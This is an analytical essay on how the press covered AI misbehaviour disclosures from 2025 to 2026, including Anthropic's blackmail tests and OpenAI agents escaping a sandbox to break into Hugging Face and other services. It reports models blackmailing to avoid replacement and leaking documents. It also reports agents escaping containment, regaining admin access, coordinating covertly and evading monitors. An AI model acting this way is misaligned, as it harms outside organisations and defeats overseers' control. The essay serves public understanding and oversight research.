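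Coverage of this kind could backfire. Bad press gives a company a reason to fix a problem it has hidden, but if the company disclosed the problem voluntarily, bad press may also give it a reason to disclose less next time.

### The fictional office

The system card covered two models in 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the previous one, according to Willison, in *System Card*. Only a short passage concerned blackmail. Anthropic set up the test like this:

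1. The model played an assistant at an invented company and could read its emails.
2. Some emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system.
3. Others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.
4. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.
5. The testers left the model two options, which were to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

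The well-known figure of 84 per cent comes from one version of this test. Claude attempted blackmail in that share of runs even though the emails said that the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not give the number. Earlier Claude models had also blackmailed the engineer in a noticeable fraction of runs.

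When the model had other options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic wrote that blackmail and similar extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. The 84 per cent is the rate within a scenario designed to provoke blackmail, while "rare" describes the model's behaviour across all the company's tests, so the two are consistent. Neither estimates how often customers would encounter such behaviour.

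### What the headlines left out

Five headlines, which are not a representative sample, suggest how the result was presented to readers. The Decoder wrote that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced", and eWeek ran a similar headline, *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. Someone who read only those two headlines could have thought the incident really happened. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* and Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* made clear that it was a test, but referred to several people when the scenario had one fictional engineer. None of the headlines mentioned that the testers had left the model only two options.

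The fifth headline, PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, also included the 84 per cent figure and a finding by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo had tested an early version and advised against deploying it. Anthropic thought the result was largely, but not entirely, due to that version's readiness to obey harmful instructions. It reduced this problem later in training, partly by restoring training data that it had accidentally left out. The headline therefore applied an early version's result to the released model. But Anthropic never ran Apollo's tests on the released model, and based its view that the model had improved on similar tests of its own.

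The articles included details that the headlines left out. eWeek and The Decoder both reported that the 84 per cent applied when the replacement shared Claude's values, and Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived". In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading only headlines with short opening texts made people slightly more worried about AI.

The headlines also suggested that the model had come up with blackmail as a way to survive. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people blamed an AI much more when it chose the harmful method itself. Claude did choose to blackmail rather than accept its replacement, but the testers had supplied the secret and closed off the alternatives.

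### Sixteen models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a longer study, which began by noting how much attention the blackmail result had received. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each one played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a global outlook and a new executive planned to wipe Alex that afternoon.

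The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. One version kept the threat of replacement but gave the model no goal that conflicted with the company's. Another kept the conflict but guaranteed that the model would stay in use, then had an apparent competitor ask it for confidential documents. For eight of the models, the table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the model took the harmful action.

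| Model | Blackmail, with both pressures | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking documents, with clashing goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0 | 0 | 44 |

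Without either pressure, no model blackmailed anyone and only one leaked documents, in one run out of a hundred. The pressures therefore caused the behaviour. But a model's rate varied greatly with the details of the scenario, so readers can learn little from a single figure for how prone it is to blackmail. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to zero when the researchers removed the clash of goals, but it then leaked documents almost every time.

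Telling Claude Opus 4 not to misbehave reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent, and an instruction not to disclose confidential information cut its rate of leaking from 96 to 75 per cent.

### How realistic the test was

Anthropic listed most of the objections to its scenario. Real workplaces usually offer more than two options. The emails put all the important facts close together, and a model might use the affair because its inclusion suggested that it mattered. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. This makes Claude's high scores less surprising, although other developers' models scored nearly as high on the same prompts. Anthropic knew of no case in which a model had behaved this way in actual use.

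Another objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave as it thinks a character in the story would. To examine this, the researchers ran the blackmail scenario 500 times and told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether the situation was real. It concluded that it was being tested in 64.8 per cent of runs and that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs that it called real and 6.5 per cent of those that it called tests. Anthropic concluded that more realistic scenarios might produce more misbehaviour.

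That is a good answer to the suspicion that the model was performing for its testers, but it is not conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledged. It also does not answer the other objections, since a model can believe a scenario is real and still be responding to a choice that would hardly ever arise in an office. The study is strong evidence that models from many developers were capable of such behaviour under pressure, but very weak evidence of how often it would happen.

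A later paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), described other test scenarios in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

### The price of openness

Much of the criticism in May 2025 concerned another finding in the system card. In tests that involved serious wrongdoing by users, the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police if it had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". Anthropic warned customers to be careful with such instructions. Many people on social media accused the company of making a model that would inform on them.

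Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, argued that the backlash could make other companies less forthcoming about their own models' behaviour. The backlash was also somewhat unfair to Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reported in *Claude 4 You* that people had quickly got models from OpenAI and xAI to inform on users in the same way. Anthropic attracted the criticism because it had tested for the behaviour and published the result.

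The timing of other companies' disclosures gives this argument little support. Goldman pointed out that Google had published a thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release in March 2025, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because it said the model was not a frontier model. Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines cannot have caused them. OpenAI opened a web page about its safety tests in the same month that Claude 4 was released. Its system card for GPT-5 in August added the test for sycophancy, after its own model's flattery had embarrassed the company.

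Anthropic itself kept publishing:

- The June 2025 study came with the code for its experiments, so that others could repeat them.
- The system card for Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025, reported tests that Anthropic said its own policy did not require.
- The system card for Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, ran to 319 pages.
- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on ways its assessment of misalignment could be wrong.

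This shows that one company did not retreat, but that company had an unusual stake in openness. One of its product managers told Goldman that it wanted to put pressure on other laboratories to be safer. The argument about a penalty mostly concerns those other laboratories, which could be running alarming tests without publishing them. Outsiders cannot count unpublished tests, so a penalty may exist without leaving evidence they can see.

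The opposing argument is that a disclosure achieves little if nobody reacts to it. Fortune (2026) reported an example in June. The card for Fable 5 described a safeguard that operated without telling users. Researchers and other users objected, and Anthropic agreed that week to be more open about it. The description was already public, but it was deep in a document that few people would read to the end.

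That pressure came from people who knew the subject, though. Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who described the people who need such information as a small minority trying to prevent serious unintended harm. They learn nothing from a headline about a blackmailing machine that they could not get from the system card. Wider coverage brings an audience that a company cannot ignore, but it also causes a good deal of confusion.

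A company may face a smaller penalty for publishing its own model's failures if it also tests competitors' models and they do badly too. The June study showed that Claude was not the only model to resort to blackmail. Buolamwini and Raji had similarly compared face-analysis software from several companies.

### A narrow fix and a broad one

As Goldman noted, Anthropic had released Opus 4 under stricter safety protocols than any earlier model, so those precautions came before the coverage. Changing the blackmail behaviour took longer and allowed a rare comparison of a narrow fix with a broad one. Anthropic published the results in May 2026 in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote that the company's own assessment of Claude 4, which found several problems besides blackmail, had shown that its safety training needed work. The news coverage was probably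 not the main reason for the project, though it may have made blackmail the obvious example.

Anthropic's researchers first considered whether training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like the blackmail, or whether the behaviour had spread from training for other skills. They decided the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model is trained on a vast amount of text.

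The researchers tried training on situations like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI refused. They then measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, although every training example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

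Next, the researchers kept the situations the same but changed the replies. They instructed the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about ethics and openness, then removed that instruction before training. The new replies explained why the unethical option was wrong instead of ignoring it. Training on them cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1 per cent.

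By this measure the problem was almost solved, but training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it does little to remove a problem but makes it harder for a developer to detect.

The researchers then tried training data that did not resemble the test. In one set, a user asks the AI for advice on an ethical problem, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The AI faces no threat, controls no email account and has no opportunity for blackmail. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this material worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best in the wider audits.

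In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model improved the advice by rewriting each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

Another approach used documents about the constitution and short stories in which AI characters behaved well. Few of these texts were about blackmail, and many of the stories were about difficult but ordinary conversations. These experiments started from models with little safety training, which blackmailed at a much higher rate, so the figures in the last row of this table are not comparable with the others.

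| Training material | Misbehaviour on the test | Wider audits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in situations like the test | 22% to 15% | No improvement |
| The same situations, with ethical reasons | 22% to 3%, or 1% with more data | No improvement |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 22% to about 1% | Best of the models compared |
| Constitutional documents and stories | 65% to 19% (blackmail only) | Better on every measure, when combined with good chat examples |

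The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A third approach, adding descriptions of unneeded tools to the chat exercises, produced a smaller gain.

The difference between the fixes also appears in models that Anthropic sold. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only products that Anthropic had trained on near copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A reporter who repeated the blackmail test would have found almost no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

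Anthropic did all the measuring, using its own audits and its own definition of good behaviour. Its researchers had an incentive to show that their methods worked, but they also reported a failure of the company's earlier approach. They said that a score of zero did not guarantee safety and that their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

### Stories about dangerous AI

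The May 2026 paper led to a second round of headlines, this time about what caused the behavior. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quoted Anthropic's view that the problem came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Kutasov and colleagues said that the model had most likely learned how AIs behave from science fiction. They argued that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Two results support this explanation. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail even though the stories did not mention it.

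These results show that fiction can influence a model's behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Nobody trained a model without the dystopian stories to see whether it behaved better. The paper also gives Anthropic's safety training a larger role than the headline suggests, so people who read only the headline would put too much blame on fiction. Science fiction was available to every model, and it mattered in the test because Anthropic's training data had not taught Claude how to act in that kind of situation.

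Research papers may have the same effect as fiction. The 2025 system card reported that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, which was probably in its training data. Anthropic added measures that largely stopped this. News stories about blackmailing chatbots will presumably enter training data too. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the effect of such stories, but they chose models for their experiments whose pretraining ended before the June 2025 study came out, so that the scenario could not be in the pretraining data.

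### How far the broad fix goes

Fixes that target a benchmark can also work beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits of long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability, which may explain why their fixes carried over better than training on one kind of scenario.

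Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, and training on advice and stories had not prevented this. The May experiments had used older, smaller models and a limited set of audits, so the two assessments are compatible. The broad methods worked better than the narrow one but still left much uncovered.

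Lindsey also described a problem for tests like the one in the fictional office. Claude Opus 4 nearly always stated what it was doing, so testers could see the blackmail by reading its messages and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 model, was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Testers may therefore find it harder to tell from a model's writing why it chose one option over another. Lindsey's team was working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

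## OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the disclosures that followed

Unlike Claude's blackmail, which took place in a fictional office, a test at OpenAI in July 2026 affected a real company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of this a week after the intrusion ended.

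The direct damage was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the models opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. OpenAI later reported that the models had also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. The alarm came more from what Kasperson and colleagues called signal value, since OpenAI had not directed the attack and did not know about it while it was happening.

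The facts came out in stages over six weeks. METR and Redwood Research, in the last row, are organisations that study risks from AI.

| Date | Who published | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in, and nobody knew whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A 23-page account of the intrusion |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI | Nine bullet points, including the use of accounts on four other services |
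| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The trouble had begun in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI; separately, METR and Redwood Research | Warnings that OpenAI had missed; an outside analysis of the agents' behaviour |

### From the victim's notice to OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and was the first to disclose it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish, using a model the company could not identify. Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement. Early coverage, such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), could not name the model's developer, so reporters could not press that company for answers.

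On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity on its internal systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

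OpenAI's review linked the break-in to OpenAI, but Hugging Face had a clue that would probably have led it to OpenAI anyway. Once both companies knew, OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet. Pressure from the press can't have played much part in those five days.

OpenAI's announcement described the company's role more favorably than the facts justified, and someone who read nothing else could have concluded that OpenAI had caught the break-in. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the alert on 19 July. But that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and at first gave no sign of a link to it.

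OpenAI had described a different failure a day earlier, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited use by staff, a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, that model had also escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. This disclosure seems to have come from OpenAI's own review.

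### Seven bullet points and 23 pages

The announcement did not give the date of the attack or explain how OpenAI's controls had failed. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, had called for a fuller account. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points for OpenAI to address.

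OpenAI replied on 24 July that it would publish a technical report, but gave no date. It had already said on 21 July that it would share more once its investigation was complete. The critics therefore probably had more effect on how much OpenAI published than on whether it published.

Hugging Face published the next detailed account, a 23-page report that gave exact dates for the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared it with the seven points that OpenAI added to its announcement on 28 July. OpenAI added two more points the next day, mostly about its outside advisers.

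OpenAI's short update named the third-party software through which the models had reached the internet, which Hugging Face had not done. It also disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services, but did not name the services. On the same day, Reuters named one of them, Modal Labs, and reported that the models had got into its systems. Hugging Face later clarified that the models had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. Because the update and the Reuters report came out on the same day, the timing doesn't show whether reporters' questions prompted OpenAI's admission.

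The two companies' disclosures differed partly because Hugging Face was examining one attack on its own systems, with OpenAI's help, while OpenAI was still going through records of much more activity. Their incentives also differed. Hugging Face gained by showing its customers exactly what had happened, while OpenAI risked lawsuits and possibly prosecution, and had outside lawyers working on its response.

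OpenAI also changed its description of the model that had done most of the work in the break-in. On 21 July it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", and a week later it called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as its next major model, Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI said it did not intend to release that model either, so the disclosure did not contradict the earlier assurance, but this second incident was more closely connected to a coming product.

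### The warnings OpenAI missed

Willison used a video of OpenAI's talk at Black Hat to write *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The sequence starts in May, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's 37-page technical report of 26 August added what its staff had noticed along the way:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, on which agents working on separate tasks left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
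- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking the security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet.

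OpenAI said that the leaders handling the July outage had not understood the significance of the message board. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should have" instead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune quoted the milder "could have".

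These facts, the most damaging of the summer, came from OpenAI's own review. Neither Hugging Face nor any reporter could have found out alone what OpenAI's staff had seen in May. Outside pressure still gave the company reasons to be thorough, since it had publicly promised a report and several state attorneys general had told it to preserve its documents. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena the week the report came out, too late to have prompted it.

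*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt had posted the 13 points in July. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. They concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test and had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how it was scored, whereas OpenAI's first announcement had said the models were after the solutions.

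The investigation's terms limit what it can confirm. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the account of the missed warnings rests almost entirely on OpenAI. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but it may leave some out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and did not answer a question about them.

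### How the story changed

Journalists first presented the incident as a story of AI models escaping. OpenAI encouraged this by describing the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and many headlines called them "rogue", a label that people soon disputed as unfair. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in a statement that OpenAI included in its announcement. He said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, a view that suits Hugging Face's business of sharing AI models openly.

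Schneier, who writes about computer security, held OpenAI responsible. He argued that the same act by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis, and he asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under US computer intrusion law. Treating the incident as OpenAI's crime calls for prosecution, whereas treating it as a model's escape calls for better containment.

After 26 August, reporters had facts for a third version of the story, in which people had noticed the problem and let the tests continue. Axios and The Next Web both put the warning signs in their headlines; The Next Web's was *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web also reported OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It also reported that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the internal model that did most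 of the work in the break-in. Each of these causes needs a different fix, and OpenAI's plan addressed most of them.

### What OpenAI changed and what outsiders can check

OpenAI took its first measures before it told the public anything, so coverage of its role cannot have caused them. On 20 July it stopped the test, blocked it from running again and cut off most internet access from the research environment. Finding its own models inside another company's systems gave OpenAI reason enough to act. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

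The longer-term measures fall into four groups, which the table lists from the easiest for outsiders to check to the hardest.

| Measure | What OpenAI promised | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents and staying within their permissions | Anyone, for released models; nobody without OpenAI's help, for internal ones |
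| Monitoring | Automated monitoring of the written reasoning of powerful models whenever they use tools in training or tests; staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Testers whom OpenAI lets in |
| Network isolation | Run risky work on separate virtual computers behind two independent barriers | Testers whom OpenAI lets in; another company might notice a failure |
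| Incident response | Clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it | Nobody directly; when another incident comes out, outsiders can compare the dates |

Tests of released products reveal little about unreleased models. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is reassuring for customers, but the models that broke into Hugging Face had none of those protections, and an unreleased model in a similar test would also lack them unless OpenAI added them.

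OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is limited evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from this one to make its monitors better at spotting similar behaviour. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported in October that an outside test by METR had found weaknesses in the monitoring. According to the article, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this. OpenAI still allowed more scrutiny than Microsoft did in 2023, when the only published checks on Bing's repairs were Microsoft's own.

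Incident response is the hardest measure to check, and it addresses the failure that OpenAI documented most clearly. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but people decided to let the test run. Better detection would not have helped unless someone had been both authorized and willing to stop the test. OpenAI says it is working towards systems that shut down severe cases automatically, but in August these were still planned.

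Researchers also warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI broadly agreed, which is why its plan includes training.

The measure that set OpenAI back most was pausing reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Training of Astra stopped for two weeks, according to a passage by the journalist Alex Heath that thezvi quotes, and Sam Altman told Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A larger training run was still on hold in late August. A delay is harder to fake than a promise, but the public could see only that a product came out later. GPT-6 Astra has since been released. Coverage of AI incidents remained heavy through the autumn, so it is too early to tell which measures will last when coverage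 is lighter.

### Nineteen cases and the Medicare portal

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour by its models, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). The cases included invented data and attempts to hide mistakes. OpenAI said that neither alignment nor monitoring was good enough for the industry to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

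By 16 October the total had reached 19 incidents, most from May or June. Reporters could not have found most of them from outside the company. If OpenAI keeps to the framework after public interest fades, it could produce the kind of record that news-based databases lack, much as the collision reports California requires do for self-driving cars. But OpenAI itself decides what counts as an incident and when to publish it. Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases as critical, yet did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

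In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, and the delay became a diplomatic problem. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had said on 28 July that it would notify the owners of affected services directly. Either its review had not found the Medicare breach by then, or the company knew and took more than a month to tell the government.

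Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and had an explanation from OpenAI within a week of the attack's end. Australia apparently noticed nothing and waited about three months for an explanation. Victims can force a company to disclose an incident by going public only if they know that something has happened, and a small organisation with no security team is less likely to know than Hugging Face was.

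### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began disclosing incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's admission. Between 30 July and 9 September it reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal anything.

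Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

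The dates suggest that one company's disclosure led the others to search their records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew. In either case, publicity about OpenAI affected companies that the first stories had not mentioned. The first face-analysis audit had no similar visible effect on Amazon and Kairos. But searching old logs takes less work than rebuilding a product, and in 2026 a company that kept quiet also risked a victim publishing first.

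OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, so stronger barriers would help OpenAI more than Anthropic, whose tests had a connection left open by error. Anthropic first had to make sure that its tests were as isolated as it believed.

Anthropic went further after a second set of cases. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Like Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers, the suspension removes the condition that made the failures possible. But it covers only evaluations, and some of the actions occurred while staff were using Claude for ordinary work. Tests without live internet access also reveal less about how a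 model behaves when it has that access.

Late notice was also a problem in Philadelphia. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website there. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October reports in Fortune and The Business Times.

METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would be more access than the six days and set of transcripts OpenAI offered in August.

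### A training delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Outsiders cannot verify this, and the decision followed four months of disclosures about models from Anthropic and its competitors. But the delay does not match any particular news story, unlike most of the fixes that companies announced after bad press.

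Anthropic's pause is longer than the two weeks OpenAI stopped training Astra after an actual break-in, but it may still barely affect the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause.

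A headline about a six-week delay could therefore make readers greatly overestimate how much the company has slowed down. However, the forecast does not show whether the delay is worthwhile, because Anthropic said it aimed to use the time for security and alignment work. If that work prevents the next model from getting into other people's systems, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Anthropic has not yet published a way to measure whether the work achieves this.

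## The "rogue AI" coverage, the polls and Congress in autumn 2026

The news since July 2026 about AI agents getting into other people's systems is a useful test of agenda-setting and of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, realizes how much solving it would cost, and then loses interest.

### How the story kept going

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face stayed in the news because companies and reporters kept disclosing more incidents. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) compared the disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect more. By mid-September, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hacked a German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that they also reached RubyGems, a major software code repository. The researchers who found the RubyGems activity said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages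 and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned with a long thread on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself, and said that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Lange (2026), in the Reuters article *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, mentioned the 10 per cent estimate but not his judgement of current models. Readers could easily have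 thought that his warning about future systems applied to the models that had been in the news all summer.

Within days, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Later that month, Australia revealed the Medicare breach. By then, the public was hearing about the danger from critics, victims and the heads of the companies that build the models.

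### The case against "going rogue"

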